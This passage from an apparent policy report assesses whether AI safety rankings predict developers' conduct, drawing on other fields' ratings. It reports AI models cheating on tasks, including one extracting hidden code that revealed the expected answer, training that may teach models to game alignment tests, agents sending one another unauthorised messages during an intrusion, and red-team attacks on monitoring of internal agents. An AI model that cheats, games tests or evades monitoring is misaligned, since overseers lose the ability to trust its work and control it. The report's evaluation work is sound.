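A more capable model can complete more tasks honestly, so it may cheat less often. The top three companies in the index also have some of the most capable models. If capability alone determined how often models cheat, Gray Swan's results would be weak evidence of how carefully the companies had trained their models, and the index would match those results only because its top companies have more capable models.

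Skill can also have the opposite effect, because a model that is better at hacking finds more ways to cheat and may hide its cheating better. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. It concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains its models, including the training meant to make them behave as intended. But its study covers only five models from two companies, so AISI can't rule out that capability matters across a wider range.

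OpenAI's record is the best evidence against a simple link between greater skill and less cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading new model, in June. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard software, all of them older and weaker. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Five months later, OpenAI had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test.

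These two results come from different tasks, so they don't measure how much OpenAI improved. METR also warns that the instructions in a test can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's summary, but if anything that makes such an unflattering result more credible.

A fairer comparison would use only tasks that every model can complete honestly, so that difficulty couldn't explain the cheating. Gray Swan describes its scenarios as ordinary tasks, which helps, but an analyst would still need each model's success rate without cheating to tell whether differences between models come from skill or training.

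### Is a model's behaviour its developer's conduct?

Presumably nobody at Google wanted Gemini 3.8 Flash to cheat, and a high rate may reflect a hard technical problem more than carelessness.

Developers decide how to train a model, what to test before release, whether to sell it with a known flaw, and what to tell customers. A company that publishes a high cheating rate in its system card has behaved better than one that finds the same rate and hides it, even though both models would get the same score from Gray Swan.

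It seems best to treat a model's behaviour as a result of the developer's conduct and to record the developer's decisions separately. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment tests was conduct that no test of released models could have captured. For each model with a high cheating rate, an analyst could check whether the developer had measured the problem before release, disclosed it, and fixed it within a set time. Gray Swan's results are a public warning to Google and xAI about Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, so their responses over the next few months will be a more direct test of their conduct than the rates are.

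## When the grade changes the conduct

Google and its customers now know that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its runs in Gray Swan's test. If Google fixes the problem because the result embarrassed it, the test will have done some good, but the cheating rate will be a poor predictor of how Google's next models behave.

Safety grades can fail as forecasts in the same way, and some raters hope companies will improve in response to them. The Future of Life Institute wants its index to counter commercial incentives by creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which launched the Stanford ranking, states that its objective is to improve transparency. An index with this aim succeeds if companies behave better than they would have without it, whether or not its grades predict which companies will behave best.

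### How a successful ranking can predict badly

Suppose a rater measures perfectly how far each company falls short of good practice. Over the next year, public pressure closes a share p of every company's gap, and unrelated events move each company up or down at random. If s is the size of those random movements relative to the original differences between companies (both as standard deviations), the correlation between the grade and later conduct is:

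r = (1 − p) / √((1 − p)² + s²)

Take s = 0.5. If pressure has no effect, the correlation is 0.89. If it closes half of every gap, the correlation falls to 0.71, and if it closes four fifths, to 0.37. By then every company has improved a lot, and the remaining differences are so small that chance largely decides the order. (The calculations in this section are original to this report unless the text names a source.)

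A worthless ranking would also have a low correlation with later conduct, but a successful one should come with better average conduct and smaller gaps between companies. The index's own scores, which are only a rough substitute for conduct, don't show this pattern. The table averages the scores of the six companies that have appeared in all four editions.

| Average score | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
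|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Meta, xAI, Z.ai | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| Gap | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.37 |

The leaders gained 0.65 points and the other three gained 0.11. If the index shames companies into improving, it seems to work mainly on those that already had the best grades, perhaps because they have a reputation for safety to protect. But changes in the grading may explain some of the leaders' gain.

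### Real improvement

The best evidence that a public assessment can improve a product comes from facial recognition. An audit by Buolamwini and Gebru found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii were much more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up a year later, in which Raji and Buolamwini tested those three companies again and added Amazon and Kairos. The three companies from the first audit had considerably reduced their disparities, while those of Amazon and Kairos were about as large as the others' had been a year earlier. General technical progress should have helped all five companies, so the first audit probably contributed to the improvement.

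Nobody has comparable evidence for AI safety grades, but the transparency index has clearly made companies publish more. For the 2024 edition, fourteen companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process, and six companies gave new details of the computing power they used. OpenAI added one clarification and gained one point.

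The index may also have prompted companies to disclose more about security than the White House commitments did. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing by the end of 2024 to show that they were protecting their model files from theft. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies described such protections, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to disclosures that the index prompted. The two studies cover different companies, though, and a description of security measures doesn't show that a model has become harder to steal.

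Companies can also stop disclosing information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its flagship model. In 2025 it disclosed none of these for its new flagship, even though the company had the third-highest score in the index.

### Improvement on paper

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in July 2026 after publishing a fuller safety framework, but its rise in rank doesn't show that the index worked, because Meta would have reached fourth without improving at all. It scored 1.10 in December 2025, just behind xAI and Z.ai. Both companies then fell below 0.9, so 1.10 would still have put Meta fourth in July.

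Meta's score did rise, to 1.32. The framework alone could explain that only if Meta's grade for Safety Frameworks had improved by 1.32 points, more than a whole letter. Other changes probably contributed, such as Meta's decision to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The new framework gave more detail on identifying risks but loosened the rule for releasing high-risk models. The institute wrote that the frameworks Meta and four other companies had published or updated "have weak teeth".

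A company can easily raise a score that depends on the text of its framework. SaferAI publishes suggested improvements for every company on every criterion, which can help a company that only wants a higher score as well as one that wants to improve its practices. A company with the median score of 18% could triple it by copying the best passages from other frameworks, without changing anything its engineers do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

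They also describe a case that shows how little a written threshold may constrain a developer. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published in August, omitted the draft's specific thresholds. The July 2025 index used evidence up to 24 June, so its panel graded xAI while those thresholds were still in place.

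Companies also tend to start with the disclosures that are easiest to make. In the 2024 transparency index, 12 of 14 companies described the risks of their models, but only five had published tests for unintentional harm and four for deliberate misuse. Companies gaming the index could produce this pattern, but so might honest companies with small budgets. Bommasani and colleagues report that some companies didn't have the information, and that at large companies a disclosure might need approval from lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives.

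### Withdrawal

xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. Its score fell by 0.52 points, and little of that can be a direct penalty. Survey engagement is one of ten indicators in one of six domains. If panellists weighed those ten equally, going from the best possible mark to the worst would cost a company 0.07 points overall. The indirect cost may be larger, because the survey gives companies a chance to describe practices that they haven't made public.

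Withdrawal from the transparency index was more widespread. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. Anthropic, Mistral and Microsoft were among the companies that took part in 2024 but not in 2025. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells mainly to businesses, although the three highest scorers that year all do.

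These refusals make the fall in the average score, from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, look worse than it was. The 2024 average left out the five companies that had refused. In 2025 the researchers scored six companies that hadn't submitted a report, and they averaged about 25 points, against about 54 for the seven that had. Secretive companies are probably more likely to refuse, so the missing reports don't explain the whole difference between the two groups.

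Comparing only the six companies that appear in all three editions is fairer. They averaged 36 points in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Part of the drop in 2025 came from stricter indicators. A company could once earn a point for an incomplete description of what its model can do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

Refusing to report didn't always lower a company's score much. Anthropic lost 5 points and Mistral lost 37, while Meta submitted a report and still lost 29. If a company can withdraw without losing many points, the threat of a low score puts little pressure on it. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have no strong reason to reach the top. All five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 edition finished in the middle group.

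### Did the grades cause any of this?

Bommasani and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult" to establish why a company changed its behaviour. Meta, for example, published its new framework as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached. Raters also look for much of what the law requires. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU's Code of Practice, and the Future of Life Institute showed its panellists how its topics correspond to laws in California, New York and Illinois. A better framework could therefore be a response to a grade, a law or both.

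No law requires companies to answer the institute's survey, so Meta's answers are better evidence that it cares about the index than its framework is. But Meta could also have answered because a new manager took a different view of such requests. xAI may have stopped answering because SpaceX took it over, or because it was annoyed at its grades.

Competition can also hide an index's effect on conduct. If rivalry would have led a company to drop ten commitments, but fear of a bad grade led it to keep three of them, the index worked, but outsiders would see only the seven broken commitments.

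Comparing graded topics with ungraded ones at the same companies is one way to separate these causes. Suppose the companies met 40% of both kinds of standard last year, and now meet 60% of the graded ones and 55% of the ungraded ones. Laws, competition and new owners may have affected both, so the index could account for only about five points of the 20-point improvement. If the ungraded share had instead fallen to 30%, the companies might have moved staff from ungraded to graded work. The difference would then be 30 points, but it would exaggerate how much safer the companies had become.

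The AI Safety Index allows a crude version of this test. It had no indicator for military use in December 2025 but has graded the subject since July 2026. By then, the four companies that loosened their pledges to pause had also reversed their bans on military use. The pause pledges belong to a domain the index already graded, so grading made no visible difference across these two subjects. Two subjects are far too few to settle the question, and a company may have commercial reasons to give up either kind of promise. A rater could run a much better test by drawing up twice as many new indicators as it needs, announcing a random half, and measuring progress on all of them a year later.

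Another approach is to compare previously graded companies with newcomers, as in the facial recognition study. In the 2024 transparency index, the six companies graded for the first time averaged 57.5 points, about one point less than the eight graded before, so an earlier grade seems to have made almost no difference. However, the newcomers could also read the 2023 indicators. Three of the six also released their models openly, compared with three of the other eight, and companies that do so tend to score higher.

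The AI Safety Index shows the opposite pattern. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral each came last in the first edition that graded them. If newcomers were no different from the rest, the chance of this would be 1 in 504 (7 × 8 × 9). But the institute didn't choose them at random. It started with mostly American companies, and the three it added later are Chinese or French. If a first grade made companies improve, newcomers' scores should also rise afterwards. DeepSeek's score rose but then lost most of its gain, and Alibaba's fell from 0.98 to 0.87.

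Companies outside the index could help isolate the effect of the law. Microsoft and Amazon have safety frameworks but no grade from the Future of Life Institute. If they strengthen their frameworks as much as Meta did before the same legal deadlines, the grade was probably not the main reason for Meta's changes. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies themselves report what they did differently because of a commitment, for example six months after making it.

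### What companies say about being ranked

Several AI developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the 2024 transparency index because customers had asked how transparent their products were. So big customers may have more influence than bad publicity, since they can take their business elsewhere.

Researchers know more about an older ranking of internet and telecom companies, the Ranking Digital Rights index, which has graded policies on privacy and free expression since 2015. Its director, Rebecca MacKinnon, told DW Akademie that 17 of the 22 ranked companies had made changes between 2017 and 2018, many of them in direct response to the previous year's evaluation. According to Ranking Digital Rights, an independent evaluator interviewed 12 company representatives in 2018, and eight confirmed that their companies had made changes to fit the index better. The Spanish telecom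 company Telefónica carried out all three recommendations from its 2019 report card, and one of its directors said the ranking helped it "a lot in improving our policies and management systems".

A 2024 study by Kogen, based on internal documents and interviews with companies and 14 civil society groups, also found that the index had influence. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the study, the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use to press for change.

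This is better evidence than exists for any AI safety grade, because the companies named the ranking as a cause. But people who agree to an interview about a ranking may be the ones who take it most seriously. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also took effect in May 2018, so many companies would have rewritten their privacy policies that year anyway. The index grades published policies, so a company could raise its score by rewriting a policy without changing its practices.

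The improvement may not have lasted either. A decade after the first index, Ranking Digital Rights (2025) reported that the largest technology companies were stagnating on human rights and in some cases becoming less transparent.

The organisation has also presented its ranking as a kind of forecast. According to New America's *Investor Update* (2018), that year's results "foreshadowed" many of the problems that later put internet companies in the news. An index can both warn of problems and put pressure on companies, but this combination makes it hard to prove wrong. If a company with a low grade has a scandal, the rater can say that it predicted the scandal, and if the company improves, that the grade led to the improvement. To make its claims testable, a rater would have to state in advance which companies it expects to improve and by when.

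## What happened when ratings in other fields were checked

Researchers in several other fields have compared ratings with later events, and they had far more to work with than nine AI developers. They studied hundreds or thousands of companies, or dozens of countries. Ratings of corporate governance and pollution contained some information about the future, though less than their buyers might have hoped, and the evidence on pandemic preparedness is mixed. In two of these three fields, better-rated organisations or countries at first appeared to do worse. (Calculations in this section are original to this report unless the text names a source.)

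### Corporate governance ratings

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, several firms sold ratings of how well companies' boards and shareholders kept managers in check. These ratings closely resemble AI safety grades because most of them were based on rules and structures, such as the independence of directors. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest rater, said its ratings could have helped some investors avoid the losses of the Enron era.

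*Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) compared the ratings that four firms had in force on 31 December 2005 with what happened next at the rated companies. Later, 419 companies, about 6% of the sample, had to correct their published revenue or expenses. Shareholders filed class-action lawsuits against 191 companies, about 3.5%. The researchers ran each test twice, once with the rating alone and once with adjustments for traits such as a company's size.

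| Rater | Companies rated | Correlation between 2005 and 2006 ratings | Did higher-rated companies have fewer corrections? | Did they have fewer lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Integrity | 6,714 | 0.56 | Yes | Yes |
| ISS | 5,059 | 0.85 | No clear link | No, they had more until the adjustment |
| GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) | 1,565 | 0.82 | Yes | Only after the adjustment |
| The Corporate Library | 1,906 | 0.61 | No clear link | Only before the adjustment |

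Of the four ratings, ISS's was the most stable and had the worst forecasting record. The stability of the top three places in the AI Safety Index is therefore not evidence that the index predicts conduct.

A company that ISS rated one standard deviation higher had 46% greater odds of a lawsuit. The difference vanished once Daines and colleagues adjusted for size, share trading and similar traits, probably because large companies attract more lawsuits and also tend to get better ratings from ISS. The researchers could separate the effects of size and rating because their sample of more than 4,000 companies included large ones with bad ratings and small ones with good ratings. The AI intrusions of 2026 also all happened at highly rated companies, the four top-ranked developers, but nine AI developers are too few to separate the effect of exposure from that of ranking.

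GMI's rating had the clearest link with corrections to accounts. Companies rated one standard deviation higher had about a third lower odds of having to make a correction. But the rating would have done little to help an investor avoid companies that later had to make one. Of the 1,489 companies with the necessary data, 108 later corrected their accounts. The table shows how well a statistical model identified those 108 with and without the rating.

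| | Financial traits only | Financial traits and GMI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Companies flagged | 98 | 240 |
| Flagged companies that corrected their accounts | 11 | 28 |
| Share of flags that were right | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| Share of all companies classified correctly | 87.6% | 80.4% |

The model with the rating caught more than twice as many companies, but mainly because it flagged more than twice as many. A forecast that no company would correct its accounts would have been right about 93% of the time. Overall accuracy can understate the model's usefulness, since investors may mind a missed problem much more than a false alarm, and 240 companies picked at random would have included only about 17 of the 108 that corrected their accounts. But the figures also overstate how well the rating predicts corrections, because the researchers tested the model on the same companies they had fitted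 it to.

A fund that owns shares in a thousand companies can profit from a signal this weak, because small advantages add up over many decisions. An engineer choosing between two AI developers makes only one decision, so an equally weak grade would help her much less.

Audit Integrity, the best forecaster of the four, relied mainly on statistical analysis of companies' accounts, whereas the others looked mostly at boards, pay and takeover defences. Its rating helped to identify companies whose shares would do badly, but hardly separated good companies from average ones. After adjustment for common risk factors, shares in the lowest-rated tenth of companies lost 0.86% a month, while those in the highest-rated tenth gained 0.21% and those in the large middle group gained 0.12%.

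This suggests that AI raters should give more weight to evidence of what models and companies do, and less to policies. But Audit Integrity had an advantage that AI raters lack, because it used companies' accounts to predict problems with those same accounts. A test of whether a model cheats is a less direct guide to whether its developer will keep a promise.

The four ratings were barely correlated with one another. Five of the six pairs had correlations below 0.1, and only ISS and GMI had a moderate correlation, at 0.48. Changes in method may have added to the noise. Companies rarely change their takeover defences, yet ISS's scores for them in 2005 and 2006 had a correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.94 for The Corporate Library's equivalent scores. Changes in method may also explain DeepSeek's swings in the AI Safety Index.

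The final version of the study, *Rating the ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010), concluded that the ratings didn't predict outcomes precisely or strongly enough to support most of the raters' claims. Guest and Nerino (2019) found more value in the ratings. When ISS downgraded a company, its shares lost 1.14% over three days, and they argue that the ratings gave investors independent information about governance. The fall in the share price shows that investors took the downgrade seriously, but not that the company went on to have more lawsuits or accounting problems.

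The study may have helped to change the ratings. In February 2010, the company that owned ISS dropped its single governance score and began to rate companies in four separate areas, according to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010). A former industry official called the study the last straw for the old score. The company also stopped giving extra credit to companies whose directors took ISS's own courses.

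Daines and colleagues suggested that raters publish how well their ratings predict future outcomes, not just how well they match past ones. AI raters could do the same, although with nine companies they would need many years to build a useful record.

### Recorded faults and recorded strengths

A study of environmental ratings by the firm KLD shows which parts of a rating are informative. KLD's judgments could lead investors to move a lot of money. In 2006, KLD dropped Coca-Cola from one of its indexes over labour and environmental concerns, and a large US pension fund then sold more than 50 million Coca-Cola shares.

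KLD gave each company up to seven environmental *strengths* and seven *concerns*. For example, a company could get a strength for a notably good programme to prevent pollution, or a concern for recent large fines. Users often subtracted the concerns from the strengths to get one score.

*How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2008) compared these ratings with official US records of pollution, penalties and spills from 1991 to 2003. It covered roughly 350 large companies a year and adjusted for industry, year and size. The table shows how companies with one more concern differed from those with one fewer, usually two years after the rating. The last column compares companies that also had the same past record on that outcome.

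| Later outcome | One more concern | One more concern, same past record |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties a year (average 1.06) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%) | 16.6% | 16.1% |

Recorded faults therefore predicted later harm, but recorded strengths did not. Companies with more strengths did slightly worse on all of these outcomes, though the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Even a recorded strength in pollution prevention had no clear link with later pollution.

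The combined score, which subtracted concerns from strengths, hid this contrast. It predicted later pollution and penalties, but only because it included the concerns. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns, so a company with five of each got the same score as a company with one of each, despite a much worse record.

Past emissions predicted later emissions better than KLD's ratings did. Chatterji and colleagues found that a model using industry, year, size and past emissions explained 83.1% of the variation in emissions. Adding all 14 of KLD's ratings raised the figure to 83.2%. The improvement was detectable, but for most purposes a reader with the past emissions figures didn't need the ratings. The researchers concluded that KLD should have given past performance much more weight and used finer scales instead of yes-or-no marks.

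KLD also missed many of the worst polluters. It listed substantial emissions as a concern for only 53% of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to their sales, compared with 81% of the 31 companies with the highest total emissions. A rater can apparently overlook a small company that pollutes heavily for its size. AI raters may likewise overlook failures at smaller developers, since reporters cover OpenAI's failures far more than Mistral's.

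The AI Safety Index also mixes strengths and faults. A panellist grading a domain might give credit for a whistleblowing policy and deduct something for retaliation against a whistleblower. Outsiders can't separate the credit from the deductions, so they can't repeat the test of KLD's ratings. If the pattern found for pollution holds for AI, a list of each company's late system cards, broken promises and failed safeguards would predict its conduct better than its strengths would, and perhaps better than its overall grade.

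Past faults may not predict later conduct as well for AI developers, for two reasons. A chemical plant can run for decades with the same equipment, so its emissions change slowly, but AI developers replace their leading models within months, and one revision of a safety framework has been a poor predictor of the next. Chatterji and colleagues also had emissions data that companies must report to the US government, regardless of press coverage. AI developers file no comparable annual count of failures, so uneven detection would distort a list of their known faults.

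### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

In October 2019, a group that included the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic tested its ratings. The index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

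An early test, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020), ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. The US came 32nd and the UK 35th. New Zealand, which tied for 35th in the worldwide index, came first. The rank correlation between index scores and pandemic performance was −0.41, so countries with better scores tended to do worse.

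Some of the data were wrong. New Zealand's recoveries came to 124% of its cases, while the UK's came to less than 1%. These errors don't explain the result, because the rank correlation between the index and deaths per million alone, using Abbey and colleagues' own rankings, is −0.40.

The Global Health Security index agreed closely with an index from the World Health Organization, but neither was a good forecast of COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a correlation of 0.82 between the two indexes, and higher scores on both were weakly associated with more deaths.

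Later studies had different results, partly because they covered a longer period. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the UK, whose scores stayed the same throughout. Countries with better scores had higher death rates early in the pandemic. By the end of 2020 there was no relationship between scores and death rates, and by July 2021 countries with better scores had lower death rates.

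Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, changed the outcome measure as well. Countries that test little report few COVID-19 deaths, so the researchers used *excess deaths*, the number of deaths from all causes above what would be normal. They then adjusted for age, because COVID-19 is much more dangerous to old people and rich countries tend to have older populations. For each country they calculated:

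comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ(uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the US COVID-19 death rate in age group i, and pᵢ is the number of people in that age group in the country. The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had at US rates.

To use invented numbers, suppose the US rate is 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 10 per 1,000 people over 65. Two countries each have a million people and 2,000 excess deaths. If 20% of the first country's people are over 65, its expected deaths are 2,800 and its ratio is 0.71. If only 5% of the second country's people are over 65, its expected deaths are 1,450 and its ratio is 1.38. Their crude death rates are identical, but after adjusting for age, the younger country did almost twice as badly.

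The table compares the studies. Some published correlations have their signs reversed so that a positive number always means higher-scoring countries did better.

| Study | Countries | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey and colleagues | 36 OECD members | Cases, deaths, tests and recoveries to May 2020 | −0.41 |
| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and the UK | Death rate early in the pandemic | −0.52 |
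| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and the UK | Death rate by July 2021 | 0.55 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 worldwide | Excess death rate, 2020–2021 | −0.11 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 worldwide | The same, adjusted for age | 0.39 |

The last result, which seems to support the index, depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues took theirs from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* and adjusted for national income, the relationship disappeared. The sources differ most for countries with low scores, where the institute's estimates are generally two to three times as high as the World Health Organization's. Many of these countries have no reliable death records, so all three sources rely on statistical models.

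Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two sources rely too heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths, which poor countries undercount. This defence is reasonable, but the institute's model fills gaps with other facts about each country. If those facts resemble what the index measures, the model could create some of the correlation, a form of contamination. Several of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, although they did publish the unfavourable results. Their main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

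Adjustments matter most when the things being compared are very different. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) found that adjusting for age hardly changed the order of a selected group of countries, with rank correlations above 0.95. Across 183 countries, the same kind of adjustment reversed the direction of the relationship. In AI, adjusting for exposure would probably matter less when comparing OpenAI with Google than when comparing either with Mistral.

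The index's measures of outbreak preparation predicted deaths less well than some of its other measures. In the age-adjusted figures, government effectiveness had a correlation of 0.60 with better outcomes, compared with 0.27 for emergency planning and 0.12 for practising those plans. The category covering political and social conditions was also the only one that still predicted lower mortality in all three data sources. Plans seem to have mattered less than whether a government could carry them out. By analogy, an AI developer's general competence and its willingness to act on warnings might predict its later conduct better than the text of its safety framework. OpenAI's missed warning before the Hugging Face intrusion shows why acting on warnings matters.

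For AI ratings, the result can also depend on when they are checked. Google's intrusions became public months after they happened, so an analyst who checked the July grades after one month could reach the opposite conclusion from one who waited two years.

The pandemic was also easier to check ratings against because one virus reached nearly every country, so each faced a version of the same test. AI developers have faced no such common event, and the faulty hacking tests of 2026 involved only a few of them. A correlation of 0.39 is very unlikely to be due to chance across 183 countries, but it would usually fail a significance test with nine firms.

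Ledesma and colleagues describe the index as an inventory of resources and plans that was never meant to forecast how countries would respond. AI raters could say the same about their grades. But readers naturally treat a ranking of preparedness as a forecast, and a rater that doesn't want its ranking read that way should say so next to it.

### Texas City and the wrong kind of safety

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured about 180. Yet the refinery's personal injury record had looked good before the explosion.

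BP appointed a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five US refineries. In its 2007 report, the panel distinguished *personal safety*, which concerns accidents such as falls and cuts, from *process safety*, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. It found that BP had wrongly treated improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. Protective clothing and handrails reduce injuries, but preventing a tower from overflowing takes working alarms, good maintenance and enough trained staff.

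Texas City shows that common failures can mislead people judging the risk of a rare catastrophe, and analysts of AI developers have to rely on such failures. A common failure is useful evidence only if it shares causes with the catastrophe. Missing system cards might be useful evidence if rushing models to release leads to both missing cards and disasters. But a developer could publish every card on time, and train its chatbot to refuse every dangerous request, while still failing to contain the models it tests internally. OpenAI's top grade for risk assessment came in the same month as the Hugging Face intrusion.

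One explosion can't show how well injury rates predict explosions in general. Investigators studied Texas City because it exploded. Other refineries with equally good injury figures did not explode. A proper test would compare many refineries, as Chatterji and colleagues compared many polluters. Refineries are also much better understood than AI. Engineers know from decades of accidents which leaks and failed alarms tend to come before an explosion, whereas AI developers have few serious accidents to learn from and no agreed list of warning signs.

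## What a ranking that tracked real safety would have to capture

BP's injury figures measured the wrong kind of safety. AI raters acknowledge a related problem: they can grade little beyond what companies choose to reveal.

The Future of Life Institute writes that this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. For example, companies rarely disclose what they spend to protect their *model weights*, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The institute looks instead at how companies assess hacking risks from their models, but a company could study those risks thoroughly and still leave its weights open to theft. The institute adds that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure.

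SaferAI may overrate companies that break their promises and underrate those that do more than they promise in writing. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. But a company can earn credit for promising an audit and then choose an auditor who lacks expertise or independence.

The table lists seven measures that would help fill these gaps. The list and the calculations in this section are original to this report.

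| What to measure | Indicator | Data source | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-through on promises | Share of promises due in the past year that the company kept in full and on time | A list of promises that the rater compiles before they fall due | Make only easy promises, or withdraw hard ones early |
| Power to stop a release | Whether anyone can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, and how often they have | Board minutes, decision records and staff interviews | Describe an ordinary product delay as a safety decision |
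| Security of model weights | How far hired attackers get, and how fast the company fixes the flaws they find | Independent attack tests | Exclude weak systems from the test, or warn staff |
| Testing before internal use | Share of new models that the company tests before its staff use them widely | Training records and usage logs | Call early use an experiment |
| Behaviour of all products | Worst score and usage-weighted average across the models on sale | Outside tests and the company's usage figures | Train models on the test, or withdraw the worst model just before it |
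| Response to incidents | Days from the first sign of trouble to containment, to warning the victims and to public disclosure | Incident logs and victims' accounts | Avoid looking for incidents |
| Changes to the framework | Days until the rater has re-scored a revised framework | An automatic archive of the company's policy pages | Edit the text quietly or in many small steps |

### Promises and the power to stop a release

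Scoring companies by the percentage of promises they keep would reward them for promising little. A company that makes five easy promises and keeps them all would score 100%, while one that makes 20 hard promises and keeps 16 would score 80%. To avoid this, a rater could use the same list of expected practices for every company and mark each practice as kept, broken, withdrawn or never promised. Anthropic's old pledge to pause would then be recorded as withdrawn, and DeepSeek's missing safety framework as never promised.

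A promise to hold back a dangerous model means little if nobody can enforce it against the company's leaders. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the institute couldn't establish which internal body, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. Stelling and colleagues checked twelve companies' frameworks for a senior executive responsible for risk, and the median score was 0%. Only Anthropic, with 75%, described such a role in detail. Seven of the companies also scored 0% on internal audit.

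A rater needs to know how a committee has used its formal power, as well as what that power is. A committee that has never used its veto may be timid, or it may never have seen a model worth stopping. A record of its objections, including those executives overruled, would help a rater tell the difference. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would also be more informative if outsiders knew who made it and who could have reversed it.

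### Security and internal use

Someone who steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards and run it anywhere, so a model's good behaviour in public tests offers no protection after a theft. A company's description of its security can't show whether the security works, and publishing a full report of an attack test would help thieves. A rater would therefore have to see the test results in confidence or rely on someone who has seen them.

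Internal use is just as hard to assess from outside. Testers have often examined only the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on whether a company monitors all internal use of its models and how staff respond to warnings. Only three of the 35 questions in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey concern internal use.

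Outsiders can test a company's monitoring directly if the company gives them access. According to METR's list of its own work, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with Redwood Research, had also found new weaknesses. These tests would not have changed SaferAI's scores for the companies' written policies.

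### Products and incidents

A rater should cover a developer's whole product line, since Google's best and worst models scored 55 points apart on Gray Swan's cheating test. It should also change its tests often. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report good results on alignment tests, outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. Keeping test items secret reduces this problem. A tester who buys access anonymously can also be more confident of getting the same model as ordinary customers.

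The institute's index already considers how companies respond to incidents, but only to publicly reported ones. Recording response dates would make comparisons between companies more exact. After Irregular warned in late July 2026 about its faulty hacking tests, Meta confirmed its case within about two weeks, while Google took about seven weeks.

A ranking that starts timing an incident when the company discovers it rewards companies that don't look for incidents. Timing should start at the first sign of the incident in the company's records, even if nobody noticed it then. For the Hugging Face intrusion, that would move the start from July to May, when OpenAI's agents began sending one another unauthorised messages.

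### Keeping a score up to date

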